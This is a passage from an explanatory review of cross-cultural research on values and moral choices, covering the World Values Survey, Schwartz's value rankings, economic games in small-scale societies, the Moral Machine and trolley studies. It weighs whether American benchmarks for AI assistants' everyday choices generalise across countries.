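The fruit basket has the same weakness. Shoppers at an American farmers' market often expect to pay extra for local produce, so choosing the $50 basket suggests that they want to support local growers. Where the open market is cheaper than the supermarket, those prices would look strange. Researchers could swap them, but then choosing the market would also save money, so the choice would no longer show that the shopper was willing to pay extra to support local growers. A faithful translation can therefore make the measurement invalid, and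 changes that fix this problem make the percentages harder to compare.

Psychologists test for invariance statistically, usually at three levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in each country. Metric invariance adds that each question is tied to the value equally strongly in every country. Scalar invariance adds that people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. Researchers need scalar invariance before they compare countries' averages. The tests work on sets of questions about one value, so they can't check a single task such as the restaurant bill.

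Passing the tests would not be enough either. *Methods in causal inference part 3* argues that they cannot address biases from measurement error or from studying too restricted a population. For example, people in two countries might exaggerate their concern for the environment in the same way on every question. Their answers could be perfectly consistent and still reveal little about how they shop. The paper calls studies with such biases "weird", which it redefines as "wrongly estimated inferences due to inappropriate restriction and distortion". A study of villagers in Indonesia can be weird by that definition, just as a study of American students can.

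Researchers can often find out more by asking participants what a choice means to them, such as why they left no tip.

### What a narrow sample can establish

A US study in English usually can't show on its own that a result holds in another country, but that doesn't mean the result is false there. We can't tell from this study whether 76% of Kenyans would choose the farmers' market, though the figure might be right. Without evidence, it would be a guess to assume either that Kenyans differ from Americans or that they don't.

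Some kinds of result are also more likely than others to hold in another country. *On the Transportability of Laboratory Results* examines games in which participants divide real money, which researchers use to measure how much people help or cooperate. How often people behaved generously depended heavily on who took part, and the usual participants differed significantly from the wider population. But when people were more generous in one game than in another, the direction of that difference was remarkably stable across samples and settings. This is some reason to trust the direction of a result more than its exact size, although the direction doesn't always hold. In the tipping example, it reverses when the custom changes.

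In a paper called *In defense of external invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook (1983) defended narrow and artificial studies against the common criticism that their samples or settings aren't representative. He argued that many experiments were never meant to describe the world outside the laboratory. Some test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and others show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

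A sample from one country is enough to disprove a general claim. If someone says that AI assistants make the choices people make, a hundred Americans whose choices the assistants don't match are a counterexample, even if the assistants match a hundred Kenyans perfectly. The American result also shows that a model can do an ordinary task differently from its users when nobody has mentioned a value, which developers might want to know even if it happened in only one country.

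Mook adds that an artificial sample or setting can sometimes make a finding stronger. Applied to AI, the argument would be that American companies built all six models and trained them on a great deal of English text, so Americans should be the easiest people for them to match. If the models fail to match Americans, they probably fail to match other people too. This argument is plausible but not safe to rely on, because three of the models preferred a date format that is more usual outside the United States, so Americans weren't the easiest people to match in every respect.

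Mook's defence doesn't cover every use of a narrow study. Someone choosing a default tip for users around the world needs to know what people elsewhere do, and the counterexample doesn't show that.

Comparisons between models on the same English prompt don't need a wider sample of participants either. On the tipping prompt, every pair of models differed significantly except Claude and Llama 3.1. Gemini's average was more than twice GPT-3.5's. That difference doesn't depend on who the participants were, though it doesn't show which model tips correctly.

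The finding that models vary less than people holds in other countries under a weak assumption. If all six models still choose the private shop every time, they will be more uniform than the people of any country where some shoppers would rather save $2.50.

Authors could make these differences between claims easier to see by stating which populations their findings apply to and justifying that choice, as Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose for every empirical paper in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*. These include populations of situations and materials as well as of people. Without such a statement, readers tend to assume the broadest possible scope. Arunasalam and colleagues name the United States in their abstract, but their title compares language models with "humans".

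SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* also asks authors to explain what their participants' nationality and cultural context might mean for the results, and to give reasons for expecting a finding to vary or not. In such a section, authors have to say what they expect in other countries, whereas in a list of limitations they can just note that all the participants were American.

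A paper on the everyday tasks might say that its human percentages describe American adults who take paid online surveys, and that results about tips and dates should change wherever the customs do. It might add that the differences between models should appear in any country when the English prompts are the same. Other researchers could then check each prediction separately. A failure in Japan would show that the finding doesn't hold there, but it wouldn't make the American result wrong.

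## Surveys of what people value in different countries

Cross-national surveys provide data such as how many people in a country worry about the climate, which is needed to estimate how people there would choose between flights. Interviewers ask people in dozens of countries the same questions, and researchers compare the answers. People in most countries rank broad values in much the same order, but countries differ widely on certain questions, especially those about religion and sex.

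### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey (WVS) and its sister project, the European Values Study (EVS), have repeated many of their questions since the early 1980s. The World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2021) combines the results of a round the two organisations agreed to run together. For example, participants rate how important family is in their life and report how often they attend religious services, apart from weddings and funerals.

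*The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes two dimensions into which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, close ties between parents and children, and deference to authority, while secular-rational values give these less weight. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which give priority to the environment, equality and a say in decisions. A country's scores on the two dimensions determine its place on a widely used map of world cultures.

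Such scores are averages, so they don't show how much people within a country disagree. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an older scale that runs from collectivism (putting the group first) to individualism (putting the person first). Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37, yet beliefs and values vary much more from person to person in Brazil than in Turkey.

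### Distance from the United States

Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich (who co-wrote the original WEIRD article) and their colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole distributions of answers. They adapted the fixation index, a measure of how much two populations differ genetically, by treating each survey question as a position in the genome and each answer as a genetic variant at that position.

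Suppose that 60% of people in one country answer yes to a question and 40% do so in another country of the same size. Two people picked at random from the combined population will give different answers 50% of the time. Two people from the same country will do so 48% of the time. The index is the difference between these figures as a share of the first:

(0.50 − 0.48) / 0.50 = 0.04

For a yes-or-no question, the index is 0 if two countries answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. Averaging the index over all the questions gives the cultural distance between the two countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers that 170,247 people in 80 countries gave between 2005 and 2014.

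The distances are easier to interpret as gaps in percentage points. On yes/no questions, the average gap between two countries is at most the square root of their distance. The last column of the table shows this upper limit for some of the published distances.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Largest possible average gap on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 16 points |
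| Singapore | 0.038 | 19 points |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 21 points |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 27 points |
| India | 0.093 | 30 points |
| Japan | 0.115 | 34 points |
| Norway | 0.124 | 35 points |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 36 points |
| China | 0.150 | 39 points |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 48 points |

Egypt is the farthest, followed by Yemen (0.200) and Jordan (0.195). Australia (0.035) is among the nearest. All the distances are below 0.3, which Muthukrishna and colleagues consider consistent with earlier evidence that people across cultures are more alike than different. But the last column shows that people in two countries can still disagree widely when the distance between them looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

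Western countries are not always closer to the United States than non-Western ones. Norway is farther from it than India or Zambia (0.083). Two countries at similar distances from the United States can also be far from each other. Sweden (0.115) and Colombia (0.102) are 0.261 apart, which is more than the distance between Egypt and the United States.

Researchers who want to know whether an American result holds widely can use these distances to choose where to test it. Finding the same result in Canada would be weak evidence that it does, because Canadians resemble Americans in many ways. Japan, which Arunasalam and colleagues named in some of their prompts, is a harder test but far from the hardest.

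But the exact order depends on the method. The team merged "very important" with "rather important" because people in some countries avoid extreme answers regardless of their views. This makes the comparison fairer but discards real differences in strength of feeling. *Machine Learning Culture* measures distance by how accurately a computer program can tell two countries' respondents apart. Its results correlate with the fixation index at 0.76, but they place Peru among the countries nearest to the United States and India among the farthest. On the fixation index, the two are almost equally far from the United States, at 0.090 and 0.093. A researcher who wants a hard test of an American result might therefore choose India using one method but not the other.

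### A shared order of values

The strongest survey evidence for agreement comes from research based on Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a questionnaire that lists 56 or 57 specific values, each with a short explanation. Participants rated each one as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers averaged the ratings of related values, such as helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, which count towards benevolence. They also adjusted for national differences in how people use the scale.

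Researchers compared people's values in three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54. In all three, benevolence (concern for the welfare of people close to you) ranked first on average. Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) came next. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism ranked in the middle, and stimulation, tradition and power ranked at the bottom.

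Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations and found that they agreed closely, with a mean correlation of 0.92 in the 13 broad samples, 0.90 among teachers and 0.91 among students. Chile had the lowest correlation of the 13, at 0.80. The nations included rich and poor ones with very different religions and political systems, so it is hard to attribute the agreement to a shared Western culture.

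Africa was the main exception. The value priorities of students in six African nations correlated at only 0.73 with the world average, but at 0.94 with one another. In all the black African samples, people rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. As a possible explanation, Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large households with little privacy depend more on obedience to rules. Some of these data were also unreliable. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not clearly separate all ten values, perhaps because the questionnaire is so abstract.

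Schwartz later helped develop a less abstract survey, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tested it on representative samples in South Africa and Italy and on 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. The values related to one another roughly as the theory predicts. This supports using the ten values in Africa, but it doesn't mean Africans rank them as other people do.

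Countries can also rank values similarly but differ widely in how much they emphasize each one. American students put benevolence first and power last, like students almost everywhere, and values in the two North American nations correlated at 0.93 with the world average. Yet American students rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international student average and achievement 1.7 above it, and they even rated self-direction 0.7 below. Teachers in Singapore rated security, conformity and tradition about one standard deviation above the average for teachers, and self-direction 1.5 below. They also rated hedonism 0.8 below that average, whereas American students rated it 1.1 above the student average.

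A correlation of 0.93 therefore does not make Americans a good stand-in for everyone else. Most of the near-perfect correlation that Huang, Qin and colleagues found between models and Americans could likewise come from a ranking of values that nearly everybody shares. It is little evidence about the choices on which people differ.

### Cooperation in sixty societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used anthropologists' descriptions of small and remote societies, rather than surveys, to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory implies that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property.

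The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies on 60 societies, chosen to represent all regions of the world, and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs. They recorded whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of others. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

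This is good evidence against the idea that a society's morality can take any form. It is weaker evidence that all seven values are universal, because the archive contained judgements about an average of only 4.4 of the seven per society. The coding rules also favoured positive results, since a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Two of the paper's authors did the first round of coding. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, agreed with them moderately well overall but poorly on fairness before the three discussed their differences. The sources are also old, with an average publication date of 1961.

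The study also doesn't show how people rank the seven values. Curry and colleagues found 18 other cases in which the values conflicted, half of them between family and group. An assistant could safely assume that a user in any country approves of both helping a brother and repaying a debt, but it couldn't tell from the study which should come first if the user has money for only one.

### Small differences on average, large ones on some questions

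Researchers can also calculate how much of the variation in people's answers is between countries rather than within them. This share would be 100% if everyone within each country gave the same answer but countries differed, and 0% if all countries had the same average.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three datasets, each with a different measure of values. The largest covered 84,887 WVS respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed to be a value that people within a country share and that could distinguish one culture from another. Conformity also set the African samples apart in the earlier study.

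Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse*, analysed answers to 243 World Values Survey questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Differences between countries accounted for 31% of the variation on questions about sexuality and 26% on those about religion, but only 9% on those about science and technology. Even on the topics where countries differed most, people differed more within countries than between them. People nearly everywhere considered family important, while the importance of religion depended heavily on the country.

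Two countries can differ widely even when only a small share of the variance in answers lies between countries. If the world splits evenly on a yes/no question, the total variance is 0.25. If 10% of that lies between countries, the national percentages answering yes have a standard deviation of √0.025, or about 16 points, so one country could be at 34% and another at 66% without either being unusual. If 31% lies between countries, as with sexuality, the standard deviation is about 28 points. A person's country can therefore be a poor guide to their answer even when the majority view changes from one country to the next.

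Small differences also add up over many questions. In *Machine Learning Culture*, programs distinguished Americans from people in another country with 95.5% accuracy on average, far better than any one question would probably allow.

Averages over a group of questions can also hide exceptions. Palikot and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for, on average, less than 10% of the variation in which qualities people think parents should encourage in children. But for obedience, one of those qualities, Muthukrishna and colleagues found in an earlier version of their paper that a country's distance from the United States predicts how much its people value it.

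People in countries farther from the United States tend to agree with one another more on moral questions, such as whether divorce, abortion or suicide is acceptable. The correlation between a country's distance and the spread of its answers is −0.71. In such a country, one default answer about divorce might suit a larger share of users than any single answer would in the United States, but it would probably have to differ from the American one.

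Testing AI assistants on tasks about explaining science would probably make an American baseline look widely valid, while testing them on tasks about weddings, sex education or prayer would make it look parochial. In Arunasalam and colleagues' audit, the email that ended with a line from the Quran belongs to the area where surveys give the most reason to expect people in other countries to choose differently. An average over both kinds of task would depend mainly on their proportions. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for each kind.

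Psychological research may exaggerate the differences between cultures. Palikot and colleagues point out that researchers often choose questions because they expect cultures to differ on them, and that journals are more likely to publish differences than similarities.

### Do the questions mean the same everywhere?

Comparing countries' scores assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in each country. Researchers disagree about whether the World Values Survey (WVS) scales have it, and even whether they need it. In 2015, Alemán and Woods tested the index of self-expression values and concluded that scores were not comparable across most countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls trying much the same test earlier with Hermann Dülmer, but the countries' patterns of answers differed so much that the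 statistical models never reached a solution.

Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that such tests wrongly require answers to correlate among individuals, because a pattern among countries can be real without one among individuals. For instance, the people in a given country who accept divorce may not be the ones who want children to be independent, yet countries where more people accept divorce may also be those where more people value independence in children. Welzel and Inglehart also argue that researchers should validate an index by checking whether it relates to other things as theory predicts, not whether its questions correlate with each other.

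Rudnev rejects this view, although he credits it with clarifying the debate. Welzel and Inglehart defended the view again with two colleagues in 2021, and Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answered them in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. The two sides disagree partly about what an index is. Answers to the questions in an index should correlate if one underlying attitude causes them all, but they need not if researchers define the index as the sum of several separate things, as an exam total adds up marks in different subjects. Welzel's team takes the second view of values, and Meuleman and colleagues object that it has not given enough theoretical reason for doing so.

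For judging AI assistants, the critics' concern matters more. An index that predicts which countries are democratic may be useful to a political scientist even if its questions mean different things in different places. But someone who wants to know what a user in Nigeria would choose needs to know what individual Nigerians mean by their answers.

Translation can change the meaning of survey questions. Schwartz and Bardi's questionnaire was available in 39 languages, and they checked each version by having it translated back into the original language. They argue that if wording had a strong influence, so many versions would not have produced such similar rankings. This is a good argument that the shared ranking is not a product of translation, but some small differences between two countries still could be.

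### From answers to actions

People may also rate a value highly without acting on it. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from many countries that link ratings to votes, purchases and environmental behaviour, so the ratings probably bear some relation to what people do. Even so, people with equal scores in two countries may not make the same choices. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that people in countries culturally farther from the United States donate less blood and return fewer lost wallets, with correlations of about −0.5. Differences in wealth or public services could explain part of this.

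Treating each nation as one culture creates further problems. India's regions are 0.11 apart on average, more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States, while American regions are only 0.01 apart. Schwartz and Bardi's representative sample for South Africa consisted of employed white people in one town. It matched the world average more closely than any of the other 12 samples, at 0.97, but it is too narrow to support conclusions about South Africans in general.

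*Worldwide evidence of cultural similarity among co-religionists within and across countries* compared 243,118 people in 88 countries and found that those with the same denomination and level of religiosity were culturally more alike, even when they lived in different countries.

*Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, which covers 95 countries, reports that more highly educated people are culturally closer to Western countries. Researchers who recruit English-speaking graduates in Lagos or Delhi will therefore probably underestimate how much Nigerians or Indians differ from Americans.

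## Experiments on how people choose in different countries

Survey participants can call fairness important without giving anything up. In experiments, researchers can give people in many societies the same choice, sometimes with real money at stake. Some patterns have appeared in every country tested, but the share of people who pick a given option often depends on where they live.

### Sharing money with a stranger

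In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money. The proposer offers part of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Responders who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

In the ultimatum game, university students offer 40% to 45% on average and refuse offers of 20% about half the time, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income hardly changes the results. By the mid-1990s, some researchers took these results as evidence of evolved motives that everyone shares, although nearly all the players had been students.

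The team therefore sent twelve field researchers to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players were anonymous to each other, and the sum was worth one or two days' wages. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reported the first results. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia. People did not behave as if they cared only about money in any of the societies. The societies differed as much in their refusals as in their offers.

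| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camp) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

Henrich and colleagues think players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp, often claiming to have caught nothing, and others share it among everyone. Most Aché proposers offered more than 40%, though nobody refused even low offers. Hadza hunters also share meat, but many do so reluctantly, because they fear gossip and exclusion if they don't. Hadza proposers made low offers, and responders often refused them.

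Some of the Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time, so an unusually generous offer is a reason to worry. The Orma of Kenya played a different game, in which each player could pay into a common fund. They quickly named it after *harambee*, the custom of villagers contributing to schools and roads, and gave 58% of their money.

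The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and how much they gained from working together. Average offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two rankings together accounted for 68% of the variation between groups. People who often trade with strangers may learn rules for treating strangers fairly. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because there were so few societies and the researchers drew up the rankings themselves. But in a second round of experiments, offers were again higher in societies with more market exchange.

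None of the individual traits the researchers recorded, such as age, sex and relative wealth, was significantly related to offers. So reweighting American results to match another society's mix of ages and incomes would have done little to predict how its members played.

### How unusual Americans are

The second round included American adults who weren't students, and Henrich and colleagues used the results in their 2010 article on WEIRD samples. In the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse the offer, the Americans gave more than any other group, and nearly twice as much as the Hadza and the Tsimané. In the ultimatum game, only the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea offered more than the Americans. Henrich and colleagues observe that the Tsimané, at the opposite end of the range, are about as representative of humanity as Americans are.

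Few users of AI assistants live by foraging, so comparisons between industrialised countries matter more here. Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment with students in a range of such countries. Each player could contribute to a group project over ten rounds. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so the group gained if everyone contributed, but each player did better by holding back. Players could also pay to take money from others.

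In an earlier experiment in Zurich, students used such punishment against people who contributed little, and cooperation rose. American, British, Australian and Chinese students behaved similarly. But in about half of the samples, many players also punished people who had contributed more than the punisher had, which cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Students in industrialised countries evidently don't all behave alike, and the Chinese result doesn't fit a simple division between the West and everyone else.

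Other experiments in the review concern how much people value choosing for themselves. European-American children worked longer at a task and did it better when they had made trivial choices about it themselves. Asian-American children were just as motivated when someone they trusted had chosen for them. In a combined analysis of experiments in 17 societies, people in Western societies were less likely to go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. These results matter for AI assistants because developers have to decide when an assistant should offer options and when it should choose for the user.

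The review also covers similarities between cultures. In research on recognising emotions from faces, what people shared accounted for 58% of the variation in results, while differences specific to a culture accounted for 9%. People in very different societies also have a similar rough sense of number. The evidence against treating American students as typical is therefore stronger for some kinds of behaviour than for others, and sharing money is one of the stronger cases.

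Later research has addressed the problem of small or unrepresentative samples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *WEIRD* describes a project that surveyed about 80,000 people in representative samples from some 80 countries. It too found substantial differences in fairness, altruism, patience and willingness to take risks.

### Objections to the WEIRD argument

The journal printed 28 commentaries with the 2010 article, most of them favourable. In one, Baumard and Sperber (2010) argue that people who behave differently in a game may share a sense of fairness but understand the situation differently. Players aren't told whose money it is or what the other person has done to earn it. The Lamelara, who hunt whales in large crews, may regard the money as jointly owned, while the Machiguenga and the Tsimané, who mostly work alone, may regard it as their own. Baumard and Sperber suggest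 testing this by telling players in each society where the money came from and how they are related to the other player.

This is close to how Henrich's team had explained the results. The disagreement is mainly about whether a different understanding of the game counts as a deep psychological difference. Predicting how much people will offer doesn't require settling this, but it matters for an AI assistant. If people in two countries differ only in what they assume about a situation, a user could get a suitable answer by stating those assumptions. That wouldn't be enough if they also disagreed about what was fair.

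Bennis and Medin accept that psychologists rely too much on WEIRD samples but doubt that WEIRD people are especially unusual. If there are a thousand possible populations, the first one researchers happened to pick has a one in a thousand chance of being the most extreme. Bennis and Medin suspect that research methods make WEIRD people look unusual. If American researchers studied humour with jokes that had made American students laugh, then tried the same jokes abroad, Americans would appear to laugh the most. If Chinese rice farmers had founded psychology by studying one another, they might now look like the outliers.

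This is a serious objection to ranking countries by how strange they are. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the differences themselves, because the American jokes would get fewer laughs elsewhere. The objection also applies to everyday tasks for assistants, because a team in the United States will tend to keep the tasks on which Americans have clear preferences.

The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch reject the division of human psychology into universal and variable parts. Results from the ultimatum game show why the two are hard to separate. People in every society tested offered more than selfishness would predict, which looks universal, but Aché and Hadza hunters seem to have shared for quite different reasons.

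The games also measure only a small part of generosity. Some of the researchers write in an essay for Evonomics that the games measure how people treat strangers in brief exchanges of cash, "not generosity to family or loyalty to friends". A Tsimané player who offers a stranger little may be keeping the money for relatives, so a low offer does not show that the Tsimané value generosity less than Americans do.

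### Forty million decisions about a car

The largest experiment on moral choices across countries was the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). In each scenario, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these decisions, in ten languages. Researchers have since given the same scenarios to language models.

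The researchers randomly varied nine features of the scenarios. They measured each feature's influence with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when that feature changes.

Suppose that 200 decisions each set a young group of pedestrians against an old one. In 100 of them the young have a green light, and people spare the young 90 times. In the other 100 the old have the green light, and people spare the young 60 times. Altogether they spare the young 150 times out of 200, or 75%, and the old 25%. The AMCE of being young is the difference:

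0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50

The actual figure for age was 0.49, so participants spared the young in roughly three quarters of such decisions.

An AMCE is an average, so it can hide differences between situations and between people. In the example, the traffic light mattered a lot, but the AMCE for age would be the same in a country where people spared the young 75 times out of 100 regardless of who had the green light. An AMCE near zero can mean that nobody cares about a feature, or that half the participants favour one side and half favour the other.

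Awad and colleagues calculated all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries, along with France and some places with French influence.

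| Feature | Preference worldwide | Differences between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| Number | More lives over fewer | Strong in all three |
| Age | Young over old | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Traffic law | People crossing legally over those who aren't | Moderate and similar in all three |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
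| Fitness | Fit over less fit | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
| Sex | Women over men | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
| Role | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak and similar in all three |
| Action | Staying on course over swerving | Weak overall |

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. Edmond Awad told MIT News that people agreed on the main preferences "to some degree", but that this varied between groups and countries. Someone relying on American answers would therefore be right about which option people prefer on these three features in most places, but could badly misjudge how strongly people elsewhere favour the young.

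The differences between countries also correlated with culture, wealth and institutions. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in collectivist countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These correlations don't show what caused the differences, because countries that differ in wealth also differ in many other ways.

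### Who visited the website

Anyone who came across the Moral Machine could take part, so the participants selected themselves. Of the nearly half a million who also answered questions about themselves, most were men, most had been to college and most were in their twenties or thirties. Participants needed internet access and had to know one of the site's ten languages, which didn't include Hindi.

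Having millions of participants doesn't correct for a skewed sample. Suppose a country has equal numbers of men and women, and women spare the young 70% of the time and men 80%. The national figure is 75%, but a sample that is three quarters male would give 77.5%. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same mix of people would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 77.5%. So despite their tiny margins of error, the Moral Machine results describe the website's visitors much better than they describe the public.

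This sample could make differences between countries look smaller or larger than they are. Young, educated people who read about technology online may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are, which would make the measured differences too small. But the site may also have attracted different sorts of people in different countries, which could create differences that don't exist between the populations. Awad and colleagues found it reassuring that their clusters resembled cultural groupings known from other research, but they warned policymakers against treating the results as definitive evidence of what societies want.

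Participants also had to pick one of the options given and couldn't answer that a person's status or sex shouldn't matter. Someone who held that view still had to choose which group to kill, and a slight leaning counted as much as a firm conviction. The preference for sparing people of higher status is therefore poor evidence that the public would want cars or assistants to act on it.

### Trolleys in 42 and 45 countries

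Philosophers have long used simpler dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path.

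In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, again collected online. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch version and least often in the footbridge version. Averaged over countries, 81% accepted it for the switch, 72% for the loop and 51% for the footbridge. Three dilemmas can be ranked in six orders, so finding the same order in all 42 countries is very unlikely to be chance.

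Awad and colleagues conclude that basic cognitive processes explain the order better than cultural norms do. That may be right, although a universal rule against attacking people would produce the same pattern. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. It was lower where relational mobility is low, meaning that people can't easily replace their friends and partners. In such places, being known as someone who would sacrifice a person for the greater good may be harmful. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

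In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier American experiments in 45 countries to test why the footbridge version troubles people. The experiments vary whether the bystander uses personal force, for instance by pushing the man instead of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch, and whether his death is the means of saving the others or a side effect.

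People in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries all objected more when the bystander used personal force. In the original American results, force also mattered more when the death was the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues found the same pattern in Western countries, but the evidence from the Eastern and Southern groups was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded.

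They found no strong link between moral judgements and whether people were individualist or collectivist. This suggests that a country's position on the individualism-collectivism scale, the best-known scale of cultural difference, is a poor predictor of how its people will answer a dilemma. It doesn't contradict the result on relational mobility, which is a different trait.

### Effects that hardly change between countries

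A much broader project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), retested 28 psychological findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Each finding was tested on about half of 125 separate samples, and 15 of the 28 held up by the usual statistical standard. The size of an effect depended more on which effect it was than on who took part, and it differed little between participants from more and less WEIRD cultures.

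The effects varied little between countries partly because many of them were close to zero. If a finding was a fluke in the original study, it will be absent in both Chile and Japan, which will look like agreement between cultures. The variation Klein and colleagues found was mostly among the larger effects. Grouping countries as more or less WEIRD could also hide differences within each group, such as one between Japan and Nigeria.

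The project also measured effects, which are differences between two conditions in the same sample, rather than each country's typical choice. Suppose 80% of people in one country accept the switch and 50% the footbridge, while in another country the figures are 60% and 30%. The effect is 30 points in both countries, but most people in the second reject the footbridge sacrifice, while people in the first are evenly split. One of the 28 findings was a trolley comparison of this kind, and it held up. Another was that people are more willing to cross town for a discount on a cheap item than for the same discount on an expensive one. That can be true everywhere even if the number of people willing to make the trip varies widely.

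But this can't be the whole explanation, because the AMCE is also a difference between conditions, and for age it varied a great deal. So did the effect of allowing punishment in the group project. In both cases, the researchers changed something whose social meaning differs between societies. Societies differ on how much respect the old deserve and on what it means to punish someone generous. A discount of a few dollars has much the same meaning in most places, and pushing a man to his death apparently does too. Researchers can't always tell in advance which kind of effect they have, so they have reason to test value-laden effects in several countries even when other effects have proved stable.

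Most of the human results in Arunasalam and colleagues' audit show what people typically chose. For example, 76% bought fruit at the farmers' market. *Many Labs 2* gives little reason to expect the same percentage in another country. It gives more support to the prediction that fewer people would choose the market if its basket cost $55 instead of $50, though the audit didn't test this on people.

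## Value questionnaires put to models

Whether an American result about AI assistants holds in another country depends on the models as well as the people. Many researchers have therefore given models questionnaires that people around the world have answered. They ask a model a question, such as how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, with the same answer options and in translation if necessary. Then they compare its answer with each country's average.

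Researchers read a model's answer either by letting it write and looking for a number in the text, or by taking the option letter that the model rates most probable before it writes anything. The results don't always match. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) cites tests in which some models wrote something other than their most probable letter more than half the time.

The comparison with people can also take two forms. Researchers can correlate a model's answers to many questions with those of one country, which shows whether the model and that country's people rate the same things highly. Or they can take one question and check whether the model's answers vary by language as people's answers vary by country. A model that gave identical answers in every language would fail the second test but could still do well on the first with many countries at once, because countries'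 answers resemble each other. In the survey data that Rystrøm and colleagues used, most pairs of countries have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95.

### The first comparisons

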